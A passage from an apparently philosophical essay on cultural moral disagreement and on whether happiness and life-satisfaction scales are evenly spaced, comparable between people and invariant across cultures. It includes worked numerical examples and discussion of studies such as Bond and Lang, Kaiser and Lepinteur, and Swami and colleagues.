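Suppose that custom in the widow's community gives widows less comfort than it gives widowers. She says she wants no visitors, so a machine that had learned her preferences would advise people to stay away. One way to test her preference would be to see whether she still refused visitors once they were willing to come and nobody would think less of her for receiving them. Until then, her refusal is weak evidence that solitude is good for her.

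The philosopher Serene Khader warns against assuming that such women have accepted their situation. A widow may refuse visitors because she lives with her in-laws and can't risk offending them. She would then want comfort as much as anyone, and her refusal would be a sensible choice among poor options. It would be a mistake to call her preference adaptive, because her housing would have limited her choices without changing what she wants.

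Many preferences that adapt to circumstances are harmless. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has not deceived herself. Distinguishing her case from the widow's requires some idea of what is good for people apart from what they want. Nussbaum's list provides one, but anyone who uses it to correct people's preferences is no longer measuring preferences alone.

### Several true moralities, within limits

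Wong grew up in a Chinese American family in the Midwest, and family duties weighed more heavily on him than on his European American friends. His mother once told him that she didn't understand the American obsession with happiness. She thought people had to earn contentment by fulfilling their responsibilities to others. He was torn between agreeing with her and wanting to be free to pursue happiness.

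Wong believes that many of the hardest moral disagreements set relationship and community against personal autonomy and rights. In a scene from the film *A Great Wall*, a Chinese girl who has learned about privacy from an American cousin objects when her mother opens her mail. The mother can't see why she should need permission to learn what is happening in her daughter's life. Wong emphasises that each side in such a conflict can accept that the other's values are important, since they may only rank them differently.

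A single function can represent both rankings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that opening the daughter's letter scores 6 for closeness and 1 for privacy, while leaving it sealed scores 2 for closeness and 8 for privacy. If closeness has weight *w* and privacy has weight 1 − *w*, opening it scores 1 + 5*w* and leaving it sealed scores 8 − 6*w*. The mother gives closeness a weight of 0.7, so opening it scores 4.5 and leaving it sealed scores 3.8. The daughter weights the two values equally, so her scores are 3.5 and 5. The function can take either weight as an input, but it doesn't determine which weight to use in deciding whether the mother should open the letter.

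Wong doesn't think every weighting is acceptable. In Marshall's interview *The Pluralist*, Wong compares moralities to bridges. People can build bridges in many ways, but a bridge has to carry people across, and its materials have limits. A morality likewise has to promote cooperation and help individuals order their own conflicting motives, given what human beings are like.

From these functions he derives several requirements for an adequate morality. It must include *reciprocity*, the returning of good for good, because people are partly selfish and won't cooperate for long without it. It must be *justifiable to the governed*, so nobody may defend an unequal arrangement with falsehoods, such as the claim that one race is naturally inferior. It must also include *accommodation*, a willingness to stay on good terms with people despite serious disagreement. A custom of comforting widows less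 than widowers would fail the second requirement if its only defence was a false belief that women naturally feel less grief.

In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Wong's 2006 book *Natural Moralities*, Christopher Gowans considers the universalist reply that a single true morality could require an act in some circumstances and forbid it in others, or permit people to choose. The same morality could then let one family open letters and another respect privacy. Wong answers that the differences also come from each group's own priorities, which neither human nature nor circumstances fully determine.

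Universalists and Wong could agree on a single measure that has the same limits everywhere and takes its weights from local custom. They would still disagree about whether a further moral truth makes those weights correct, but they could use the same measure without settling that dispute.

Gowans also questions how universal Wong's limits are. Wong's case for reciprocity assumes that self-interest is deep-seated in everyone. Mahayana Buddhists hold that every person can, with great difficulty, overcome self-interest entirely and seek enlightenment for the sake of all beings. They would regard Wong's account of human nature as incomplete, so cultures could disagree even about what the limits are.

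### Demands that differ all the way down

Gilbert Harman, who supervised Wong's doctoral thesis, held a more radical view. According to Harman, two people can be subject to different moral demands without any more basic demand on both that explains the difference by their situations. He called this "normative moral relativism", though it is not a claim about tolerance. The English and French drivers are not an example of it, because the same rule about law and custom applies to both.

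His argument has two steps.

1. A moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance of the facts, a failure to think something through, or a mental defect such as irrationality.
2. Some people reject a demand that applies to others without any such failing, and neither they nor the others accept, or are failing to accept, a more basic demand that would explain the difference.

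Harman illustrates the second step with the American philosopher Richard Brandt's research among the Hopi, a Native American people. He thinks that a demand not to cause animals needless suffering applies to typical middle-class Americans, but that a typical Hopi does not accept so strong a demand. He sees no sign that the Hopi are ignorant or irrational. He also suggests that some professional criminals rationally reject the demand not to kill.

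An obvious objection is that something must explain why a demand applies to one person and not another, and that it must be a moral principle covering both. Harman replies that the explanation may simply be that accepting the demand is rational for one person and not for the other. The requirement to be rational applies to both, but it isn't a moral requirement.

Harman's reply makes his position consistent, but the first step is hard to accept because it implies that the demand not to kill does not apply to a hired killer who rationally rejects it. Many philosophers would say that it applies whether or not he has any motive to obey it. The Hopi example depends less on this implication, but it relies on one philosopher's account of Hopi moral views, and an unnoticed difference in belief about animals could still explain the disagreement.

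In a later piece, Harman compares moral claims to claims about motion, since an object moves only relative to some background. If he is right, a function that takes a person's moral framework as an input could output what that person ought to do. The neighbour could also use it to see how his story looks from each family's framework. But he could not use any score to find out which family is right, because on Harman's view there would be no such fact outside the frameworks.

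### What the studies found

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people to rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (supremely important). A supplement to *Is it good to cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) summarises a survey of this design with 40 samples of about 200 students and teachers in 20 countries. It lists conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism as "close to universals". Tradition, conformity and benevolence mattered more in communal societies, while self-direction, stimulation and universalism mattered more in contractual ones, where relationships depend more on agreements between individuals.

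In 2001, Schwartz and Anat Bardi looked for similarities, using representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, teachers from 56 and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism were consistently the most important values, and power, tradition and stimulation the least. These surveys show that cultures largely share the same values but weight them differently. Respondents rate values in the abstract, however, so two people can give "honouring parents and elders" the same rating and still disagree about what it requires at a funeral.

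In *Is it good to cooperate?*, Curry and colleagues tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. The researchers searched ethnographic accounts of 60 societies, drawn from more than 600 sources. They found 962 judgements of these behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a show of dominance.

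This is strong evidence of shared values, though the passages reflect what anthropologists chose to record, and not every behaviour appeared in every society's record. According to Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, Curry concluded that everyone everywhere shares a common moral code. The study can't support so strong a claim, because it did not compare how societies rank the seven behaviours. Two societies that approve of both helping kin and deferring to superiors may disagree about whether to hide a brother from the chief. The result also fits Wong's view, which predicts that all adequate moralities share some features.

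The anthropologist Clark Barrett and his colleagues found more variation in a 2016 study of 322 people in eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and a rural community in Ukraine. Participants judged stories about wrongs, such as theft and poisoning a water supply, done either on purpose or by accident. Intentions and excuses affected these judgments at least somewhat in every society, but far more in some than in others. They mattered much less on the Fijian island of Yasawa than in Los Angeles.

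This apparent difference in the weight people give to intentions could come from a belief, common in that part of the Pacific, that one can't, or shouldn't, guess what is in another person's mind. Someone who believes this may care about intentions but refuse to base a judgement on them.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, show how easy it is to mistake one kind of difference for another. In Madagascar, people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch found that people understood the role of intention even in these cases, but treated blame and the threat to society as separate questions. An observer who missed this distinction might conclude that intention doesn't matter to them.

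People in different places may also judge in the same way but reach different verdicts. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to consider a wrong less serious if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. People who reason in the same way may therefore condemn different acts if their local authorities approve of different things.

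The largest of these studies was the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. Edmond Awad and his colleagues reported in 2018 that it had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players chose which of two groups the car should spare, and the groups differed in features such as age, sex, number and whether they were obeying the law. The strongest preferences overall were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries.

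These results mainly show different weights, but a difference in weight can reverse a decision. Suppose every life counts as 1 and a child's life gets a bonus. If the car must hit either one child or two old people, a bonus of 1.2 saves the child (2.2 against 2), and a bonus of 0.5 saves the old people (2 against 1.5).

The players were volunteers and disproportionately young men, so they don't represent their countries. They also had to choose someone to save, and the game didn't record their reasons. A player who spared the young may have thought that young people had more years to lose, or that their families would suffer more.

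None of these studies asked directly whether people value something that benefits nobody, such as honouring the dead for its own sake. The neighbour's family and the widow's could be disagreeing about exactly this. The evidence makes it likely that the families share many other values, but it doesn't show that they share this one.

### Disagreement within a culture

A national average can hide wide disagreement within a country. In 2011, Schwartz and the psychologist Ronald Fischer analyzed three sets of surveys, the largest covering almost 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values mattered most, and rejected the strong claim that culture determines values. Of the values they studied, only conformity seemed a good candidate for one that members of a culture share and that sets them apart from other cultures.

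An accurate national average can still be a poor guide to what an individual wants. Suppose 60 percent of people in one country would welcome a joke during mourning, compared with 40 percent in another. A visitor who went by nationality would joke with everyone in the first country and nobody in the second. She would be wrong about 40 percent of the people in each, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

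Averages can also favour those who set the rules. Suppose a community's men approve of giving widows less comfort and its widows object. If the majority's view is measured as "the custom", the widows' objection counts as a deviation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for relativists. If a moral claim is true relative to a society's code, then someone who challenges the code seems to be wrong by definition. A relativist can answer that the code's fundamental standards may support the dissenter, but this answer fails if she rejects those standards too.

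People also belong to several groups at once. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Confucian families in the United States who think American society should make different moral choices. American norms seem to count against their view, but they also belong to a Confucian tradition whose norms support it. Gowans thinks Wong needs to explain what is true for people whose groups disagree. If the answer depends on each person's mixture of groups, moral truth starts to vary from person to person, which Wong wants to avoid.

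A formula that records a family's custom as a single number is hard to apply to someone who belongs to two families with different customs. For example, a widow may have been born into a family that forbids laughter during mourning and married into one that allows it, and her children may side with either. Someone has to decide which family's custom counts as hers before applying the formula to her, and she may disagree with that decision.

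## Whether one scale can record degrees of mood

A single number is a poor record of custom for a widow who belongs to two families, and it can be a poor record of mood too. The visitor's formulas used one number for the neighbour's mood, much as surveys ask people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10. One number may leave out important differences between moods. The steps on the scale may also represent unequal amounts of feeling, and two people who both answer 7 may not be equally happy.

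### What one number leaves out

Psychologists often describe a mood by its *valence*, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it feels, and its *arousal*, which is how much energy or tension comes with it. The American psychologist James Russell published a well-known version of this model in 1980. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, and calm is pleasant and low. Anxiety is unpleasant and high in arousal, and gloom is unpleasant and low.

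A happiness mark records at most valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a mood is. Suppose the neighbour marks 3 out of 10 on Monday, when he is agitated and can't sit still, and again on Thursday, when he has hardly left his chair. If the two moods are equally unpleasant, 3 is the right mark both times. But the visitor might do well to suggest a walk on Monday and to sit with him on Thursday.

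Valence may be more than one quantity. In the 1980s David Watson and Auke Tellegen argued that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are largely separate dimensions, because people's scores for words such as "enthusiastic" were only weakly related to their scores for words such as "distressed". In 2001 Jeff Larsen and colleagues found that students were more likely to report feeling both happy and sad on their graduation day than on an ordinary day.

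The neighbour might tell stories about his brother one evening and rate his pleasant feelings 7 and his unpleasant ones 6, which gives a balance of 1. The next evening he might sit numbly in front of the television and rate them 1 and 0, which also gives a balance of 1.

Other psychologists think Watson and Tellegen overstated the separation. Many of the mood words they used describe high arousal, so "enthusiastic" is not the exact opposite of "distressed". Errors in people's answers can also hide a real opposition, and someone who reports both joy and distress over a month may have felt them on different days. It is safer to call the two kinds of feeling partly independent.

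A defender of a single measure can reply that a score can rate how good a mood is without fully describing it. Monday's agitation and Thursday's listlessness may be equally bad to live through. The visitor still needs to tell them apart when she chooses what to do, so her function should take arousal as an input.

This reply works less well for the evening of stories. A hedonist who counts only the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling must rate it no higher than the numb evening. If the neighbour would much prefer the stories, the hedonist has to either give pleasant feelings more weight or admit that he values something besides how he feels.

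### Whether feelings come in amounts

A score also needs feelings to differ by amounts, not just in order. Plant (2020) argues in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* that they do. Most people would agree that a bath of sulphuric acid would feel at least twice as bad as a stubbed toe. They can't say exactly how many times worse, but Plant compares this to guessing how much heavier Mount Everest is than Mont Blanc, where a vague guess doesn't show that there is no exact answer.

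He answers the objection that reading a book and falling in love are too different to share a scale by citing the philosopher Roger Crisp, who says that both are pleasurable to some degree. He adds that people are about as willing to answer questions about their happiness as about their marital status. This last point is weak evidence, because it shows that people can place themselves on the scale but not that its points are evenly spaced.

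### Why spacing matters

The American General Social Survey asks people whether they are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". Researchers usually number these answers 1, 2 and 3 and take the average. If everyone in one group answers "pretty happy" and another group splits evenly between the two extremes, how their averages compare depends on the numbers researchers choose.

| Numbers for the three answers | Everyone "pretty happy" | Half "not too", half "very" |
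|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| −3, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 |

Each row keeps the answers in the same order, but the groups tie in the first row, while the split group leads in the second and trails in the third. If the answers give only an order, the survey provides no basis for choosing one row over another. The utility theorem used lotteries to fix the size of the gaps between outcomes, but the survey answers don't involve lotteries.

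The wider spacing at the bottom of the third row is a claim about how bad people feel. It may look like a way of giving extra weight to the unhappy, but Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, warn against confusing the two. Someone can accept or reject the claim about spacing regardless of whose feelings she thinks should count most.

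### Bond and Lang's result

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Bond and Lang argue that this problem affects almost all research on average happiness. They treat each answer as covering a range of a continuous quantity. Two groups can then be ranked without assumptions about spacing only if one has a larger share of people above every possible level of happiness. They show that in large samples the estimated distributions nearly always cross, so some way of stretching the scale reverses the ranking.

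A common statistical method assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose group A's curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B's has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Group A is happier on average. But the same survey answers would fit equally well if the curve described the logarithm of happiness. A group's average happiness would then be e raised to the power of the curve's mean plus half its variance. That gives e^1.5, or about 4.5, for group A and e^1.925, or about 6.9, for group B. Group B now has the higher average because its members differ more in happiness, and the new scale widens the gaps between high values the most.

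Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in all of them by stretching the happiness scale in ways they considered plausible. The questions included whether an American programme that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods made them happier, and whether men have become happier relative to women.

### Kaiser and Vendrik's reply

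Kaiser and Vendrik reply that renumbering the answers can reverse a result only if the effect changes direction somewhere along the scale, and that researchers can check for this. To test whether marriage makes people happier, for example, a researcher can split the scale at each possible point and see whether married people are more likely to be above it. If they are more likely at every point, no renumbering can reverse the result.

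Their main example is the Easterlin paradox, the claim that long-run economic growth doesn't raise a country's average happiness. In American data from 1973 to 2006, the share of people who were "very happy" fell as income per person rose, but so did the share who were "not too happy". With the answers numbered 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly, because the share of the very happy fell about 2.11 times as fast as the share of the not too happy. But average happiness rose if the step from "not too" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty" to "very happy".

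However, the fall was not statistically significant, and any such rise would also fall short of significance, even if the upper step shrank almost to nothing. So in these data, renumbering changes the sign of an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

Bond and Lang obtained significant reversals by also letting happiness vary among people who gave the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call this approach highly speculative when renumbering the answers can't reverse a result on its own. They also analysed a large German survey and found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the variables of interest. Whether a reversal is plausible depends on how people actually space the answers. Kaiser and Vendrik argue that the spacing is roughly even, though less so on scales with as few as three answers.

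Plant bases another argument for even spacing on a study that asked people about their feelings twice, a week apart. Scores typically changed by about the same amount for happy and unhappy people. If each mark stood for twice as much happiness as the one below it, the actual mood of someone at 8 would have to swing about 32 times as widely as that of someone at 3. Plant finds this hard to believe, though his argument assumes that happy and unhappy people have mood swings of similar size.

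### How people space the marks

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ran an experiment in April 2026 to measure the spacing directly, with 549 people in Britain and 578 in the United States. Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a slider for each number and moved the sliders until the distances matched how they had understood the scale. The two ends were fixed, and the other sliders started in random places so that the display wouldn't suggest an answer.

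Kaiser and Lepinteur score each person's spacing from 0, when all the gaps are equal, to 1, when a single gap takes up the whole scale. The score is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. With three answers, the score equals the difference between the two gaps divided by their sum. The numbers 1, 2, 5 have gaps of 1 and 3, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The numbers −3, 2, 3 have gaps of 5 and 1, so the score is 4/6, or about 0.67.

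The average score in the experiment was 0.174, after corrections for careless answers and for people who had not moved the sliders far enough. About 36 percent of participants said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. By this standard, both uneven numberings in the table are extreme. The reversal in the Easterlin example requires a score of about 0.36, twice the average, though the experiment used eleven marks and the American survey only three.

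A slider position is also a report of a private feeling, so the experiment alone can't settle the matter. But other methods gave similar scores. When people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, the score was about 0.14. The same test for weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. Kaiser and Lepinteur also cite evidence that people's satisfaction with their jobs, homes and health predicts whether they leave or change them, and that the relation is close to a straight line. Overall, the evidence suggests that people space the marks a little unevenly.

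### Good directions and poor exchange rates

Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on well-being in leading economics journals. For each estimate, they looked for the mildest uneven spacing that would reverse its sign. They found such a spacing for about 60 percent of the estimates. When they allowed only spacing no more uneven than the averages they had measured, 0.15 to 0.20, the share fell to about 25 percent.

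Even 25 percent overstates the danger to published conclusions. Most of the estimates were for background variables, such as age or family size, that the papers didn't print. Many were close to zero, and their signs were already uncertain. Plausible spacing reversed almost none of the statistically significant estimates that the papers discussed. The method also searches for the most damaging spacing, so a "reversible" result could be wrong but isn't necessarily likely to be.

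The size of one effect relative to another is much less reliable. Economists use such comparisons to put a price on things that have no market. For example, they ask how much extra income would offset the loss of life satisfaction from unemployment. In the 2025 version of their paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur examined nine studies that included both unemployment and household income.

In studies that compared different people at one time, the effect of unemployment was on average 2.37 times the effect of one unit of income on a logarithmic scale. Someone who lost a job but kept the same household income would therefore need about 11 times that income (e^2.37) to be as satisfied as before. Under plausible spacing, the ratio ranged from 1.32 to 3.29, which puts the income multiple between about 4 and 27. In studies that followed the same people over time, the ratio ranged from 3.23 to 9.14, and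 the multiple from about 25 to more than 9,000. The measured effect of income in those studies was very small, so a small change in that effect altered the ratio a great deal.

According to all these figures, unemployment makes people less satisfied and income makes them more satisfied. A government could rely on the figures to decide whether unemployment matters, but not on any one of them to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Kaiser and Lepinteur also found much the same pattern in 16 papers on trust, attitudes to risk and other subjects that researchers measure with similar scales.

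The visitor's choice between a joke and sympathy is just as sensitive. By the earlier invented ratings, with 70 percent of people cheerful, the joke averaged 6.6 and sympathy 5.2. Suppose that on an evenly spaced scale the marks behind those averages, 1, 4, 8 and 9, really belong at 1.2, 5.8, 8.5 and 8.8. If the remaining marks are spread evenly between these, the spacing scores about 0.14, which is less uneven than the average in the experiment. The averages become

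joke: 0.7 × 8.8 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 6.52

sympathy: 0.7 × 5.8 + 0.3 × 8.5 = 6.61.

Sympathy now has the higher average, so a visitor who goes by the averages would change her policy, although nobody has changed an answer. But the joke is still better for cheerful people and sympathy for grieving ones, and any spacing that kept the marks in order would give the same result. So if she can find out which kind of person she is visiting, she doesn't need to know how the marks are spaced.

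### Comparing one person's feelings with another's

Averages like these also assume that a point means the same for everyone. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins denied that anyone could test whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. According to Plant, Robbins also thought economics did not need to measure feelings, only to know which options people preferred. Many economists still share his doubt about comparing satisfaction, and the utility theorem does not resolve it, because the theorem does not set the zero or unit of each person's scale.

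Plant lists four conditions that together would make happiness ratings comparable. Feelings must come in amounts, people must space their ratings evenly, each person must keep the same end points over time, and different people must use the same end points. He compares people's scales to measuring sticks, which might be bent, change length, or differ in length between people.

Plant bases his case for shared end points on the fact that people who answer a survey want to be understood. They can't consult each other about what 10 means, so they look for the meaning that others are most likely to choose. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such problems by asking students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station. Plant suggests that the equivalent for a happiness scale is to let 0 and 10 stand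 for the worst and best that anyone actually feels, with equal steps between. If 10 meant the greatest happiness conceivable, answers would cluster around the middle.

If Plant is right, the theory solves the earlier puzzle about a cheerful man and a grieving man in the same room. Doubling the cheerful man's numbers would no longer be harmless, because both men's scales would have the same length. Whether equal gains in happiness are equally valuable would still be a moral question, as Plant notes.

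The evidence for shared end points is thin. Plant observes that answers from around the world cover the whole scale and roughly follow a bell curve, as his theory predicts. But the answers could follow the same pattern if each person used 10 for the best day of her own life, and he cites a small study in which American students seemed to judge their happiness against their own past. Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiment provides no evidence on this question, because it fixed the ends of the line for everyone. Bond and Lang report that their tests consistently rejected the assumption that all groups turn feelings into answers in the same way.

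Some researchers try to detect differences by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary person. One such description is of John, a 63-year-old widower who still spends much of his time thinking about his wife, has heart trouble and often sees his grandchildren. About 30 percent of Germans in one study considered him satisfied or very satisfied with his life, and another 30 percent considered him dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. If they all imagined the same state of mind, they must have used the words very differently. Plant thinks it more likely that they disagreed about how John feels. His explanation is more natural, and it means that the method can't separate differences in scales from differences in opinion. (Comparisons between countries raise the further problem of translation.)

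In a large survey, individual differences matter less. If some people use a longer scale and others a shorter one at random, the differences cancel out in the average. The visitor can't average them out because she has only one neighbour's mark to interpret.

Even that neighbour may not use the scale the same way from year to year. Suppose he marked 7 before his brother died and marks 7 again two years later. He may have recovered, or he may have lowered his idea of what a 10 would be. Plant thinks we usually don't need the second explanation. People report recovering from bereavement but not from unemployment or disability. If they adjusted their scales after every misfortune, they would seem to recover from all three.

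He also cites a study of Germans who had reported their life satisfaction for many years. Each picked, from nine simple graphs, the one that best matched their memory of how satisfied they had been over time. Their choices largely matched the answers they had given in those years. People whose scales had shifted could produce this match only if their memories had gone wrong in exactly the right direction. But the match was only between broad patterns, so smaller shifts could have gone unnoticed.

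### Whether a passing mood changes the answer

A bad afternoon might also lower the neighbour's mark for his life as a whole. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore had interviewers telephone people on sunny and rainy days. People reported being less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their current mood as a clue to how their life is going, but ignore it once they notice that the rain may be causing it.

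Later studies have not found a strong effect. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the weather with the life satisfaction that more than a million Americans reported over five years. Most kinds of weather made no difference, and the differences they did find were tiny. In 2017 a group that included Lucas published nine further experiments on mood and life satisfaction, and any effects were generally small. The original experiment was much smaller than these later studies, so it probably exaggerated the influence of mood.

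Plant likewise considers the effect of mood fairly small, and adds that it cancels out across many people if everyone answers under similar conditions. Mood is therefore less of a concern in a national survey of life satisfaction. For one person, a researcher can average answers from several days. The visitor could ask her neighbour every day for a fortnight and get a good estimate of his life satisfaction, but the average wouldn't show how he feels this afternoon.

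## Whether a well-being scale means the same across cultures

The neighbour's answers would be hard to compare with those of his brother's widow, even if both answered every day for a fortnight. She comes from another culture and may answer in another language, so her 5 could mean as much satisfaction as his 6. Governments face the same difficulty when they compare countries. According to *Comparability and reliability of the positive and negative affect scales*, most research that ranks countries by well-being uses average scores on one questionnaire or a single question, generally without checking that the answers are comparable.

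Even if a questionnaire measured personal satisfaction equally well in both families, so that their answers were comparable, the widow's relatives might care more about harmony at home.

### Structure, loadings and intercepts

The most widely used questionnaire on the subject is the Satisfaction With Life Scale. It has five statements, and people usually rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. To compare groups, researchers assume that the answers depend on a hidden quantity, the person's actual satisfaction:

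average answer = intercept + loading × satisfaction.

The loading is how much the answer rises when satisfaction rises by one unit. The intercept is where the answer starts from. (A straight line like this also takes the answers to be evenly spaced.) Measurement invariance then comes in three levels, each stricter than the one before:

- *Configural invariance*: the questionnaire has the same structure in every group, so all five statements reflect one hidden quantity.
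- *Metric invariance*: each statement also has the same loading in every group.
- *Scalar invariance*: each statement also has the same intercept, so equally satisfied people give the same answers on average, whatever group they belong to.

Suppose people in the neighbour's country and the widow's country are equally satisfied, at 4 on the hidden scale, and every loading is 1. In his country every intercept is 1, so the average answer to each statement is 1 + 1 × 4 = 5. In hers, three statements have an intercept of 0, perhaps because people there think it boastful to agree with those statements.

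| Statement | His country | Her country |
|---|---|---|
| My life is close to my ideal | 5 | 5 |
| The conditions of my life are excellent | 5 | 4 |
| I am satisfied with my life | 5 | 5 |
| I have got the important things I want | 5 | 4 |
| I would change almost nothing | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 4.4 |

His country appears to lead by 0.6, though nobody in it is more satisfied. If it really were ahead by two points, the same fault would exaggerate its lead.

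Because the loadings match, researchers can still compare how closely money goes with satisfaction in the two countries. They can also compare the countries on the first and third statements alone, which correctly show no gap. When only some intercepts match, researchers call the result *partial* scalar invariance.

### Sixty-five nations and five statements

*Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of the scale so far, with 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. The researchers divided them into 72 groups, because six nations used more than one language, and tested three levels of invariance on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. A model that required only the same structure in every group scored 0.983. Requiring equal loadings lowered the score to 0.961, a drop slightly larger than the 0.02 or so that the researchers were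 prepared to accept. Requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.853, a drop of 0.108 when the limit was about 0.01.

A separate analysis tested which groups each statement worked the same way in. All five statements had matching loadings and intercepts in only seven of the 72 groups: Cyprus, Lithuania, Serbia, Slovenia, and the English-language samples from Canada, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates.

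The statement about "excellent" conditions caused the most trouble. Swami and colleagues suggest that people in some countries may think a person can be satisfied without excellent conditions, or may not consider them desirable. They also cite interviews about what satisfaction meant to people. German participants talked mostly about basic needs, such as having somewhere to live, while Chinese participants mentioned good living conditions, such as a high income. Older men in Britain talked about adjustment and contentment, while older men in India talked about closeness to their children.

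The scale did better when Swami and colleagues relaxed the test. They left out Iraq, Nigeria and the Arabic-language sample from the United Arab Emirates, and required equality only for the items "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal" and "I am satisfied with my life". They concluded that researchers can compare countries on this basis, with caution. The result was borderline by their own standards, since the fit fell by 0.014, more than the limit of 0.01, and a second index missed its limit by a wider margin.

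An earlier study of company managers independently supports the choice of those two statements. In *Measurement Invariance of the Satisfaction With Life Scale Across 26 Countries*, Jang, Kim and colleagues also found that the structure and loadings held across countries, while the intercepts of the other three statements did not. Their participants were very different from those in the later study, who were mostly recruited online, so the two studies are unlikely to have picked the same two statements by chance.

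Neither study supports the usual practice of averaging all five answers and ranking countries by the result, and Swami and colleagues advise against it. Comparisons by gender and age are safer, because the scale reached full scalar invariance between women, men and people of other genders, and between three age groups.

Language may explain some of the differences between countries. In all six nations with more than one language version, the intercepts differed between versions, though only narrowly in Canada, China and India. A translator has to decide, for instance, whether to render "strongly agree" as "very much agree" or "highly agree", and small choices like this can shift the answers. People who speak different languages in one country may also differ in other ways.

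### Surveys that ask a single question

Many large surveys measure well-being with a single question about how happy people are, or how satisfied they are with life as a whole. The usual method for testing whether a scale means the same across cultures needs at least three questions, so researchers can't use it on one alone. They can instead group the question with related ones from the same survey, such as one about health, and treat the group as a short questionnaire.

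This approach has been applied to 45 sets of survey data from 1976 to 2018, and the results favour the question about happiness over the one about life satisfaction. In 13 sets, the happiness question worked the same way in more countries than the satisfaction question did, and in three sets it did so in fewer. The two did equally well in 19 sets, and the remaining sets lacked one of the questions. In the 2017 World Values Survey, the happiness question worked differently in four countries and the satisfaction question in twelve.

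The word "happy" is hard to translate. The Polish poet Stanisław Barańczak observed that the equivalent words in Slavic languages usually describe rare states of bliss or complete satisfaction with serious things, such as love or the meaning of life. A Pole could be as cheerful as an American and still hesitate to use the Polish word for "happy".

The evidence for single questions is also weaker than that for the five statements. A person can be ill and happy, so if health affects happiness more in one country than in another, a valid question about happiness may seem to work differently in the two countries.

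### Distortions that the tests miss

Suppose modesty lowers every answer in the widow's country by 1, instead of only three of them. People there are still at 4 on the hidden scale, but every intercept falls from 1 to 0, so each average answer is 0 + 1 × 4 = 4. A researcher sees only the answers, and an intercept of 1 with a hidden score of 3 would give the same average, because 1 + 1 × 3 = 4. She would conclude that the intercepts match and that people in the widow's country are less satisfied, at 3 instead of 4.

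Researchers cannot tell these two explanations apart from the answers alone. The same is true whenever a distortion changes each answer in proportion to its loading. Passing the test for scalar invariance therefore means that all the statements indicate the same gap between two countries, but such a distortion could still have produced that gap.

Partial invariance offers less protection. If researchers rely on only two statements, a distortion that affects both in the same way will go unnoticed. A culture that discourages people from praising their own lives might well lower scores on both "close to my ideal" and "satisfied with my life".

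### Whether people want what the scale measures

A questionnaire could measure life satisfaction accurately in every culture without showing how much people value it, and some cultures value it less than others do.

Defenders of life satisfaction as a measure can argue that it lets each person set the standard. One person can judge her life by how well her family gets along, and another can judge his by what he has achieved. *Worldwide Well-Being* partly supports this view. It reports that people across the globe tend to assess how much they like their lives, and that they judge this both by whether their lives meet universal human needs and by their culture's idea of a good life.

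But someone can judge her satisfaction correctly and still not think it's the most important thing. David Wong's mother, who didn't understand the American obsession with happiness, might have answered the question accurately while thinking it unimportant.

The same problem arises with feelings. Jeanne Tsai, a Stanford psychologist, distinguishes *actual affect*, which is how people feel, from *ideal affect*, which is how they would like to feel. In 2006 she and two colleagues reported that European Americans and Asian Americans valued excited positive feelings more than Hong Kong Chinese did, and that Hong Kong Chinese and Asian Americans valued calm positive feelings more than European Americans did. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for how people actually felt. In all three groups, people whose feelings were further from their ideal tended to be more depressed.

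Suppose the neighbour and the widow both rate their excitement 3 and their calm 7. A measure that averages pleasant feelings gives them both a 5. But if he wants excitement and she wants calm, she is much closer to how she wants to feel, and a visitor who tried to liven up her evening would make it worse.

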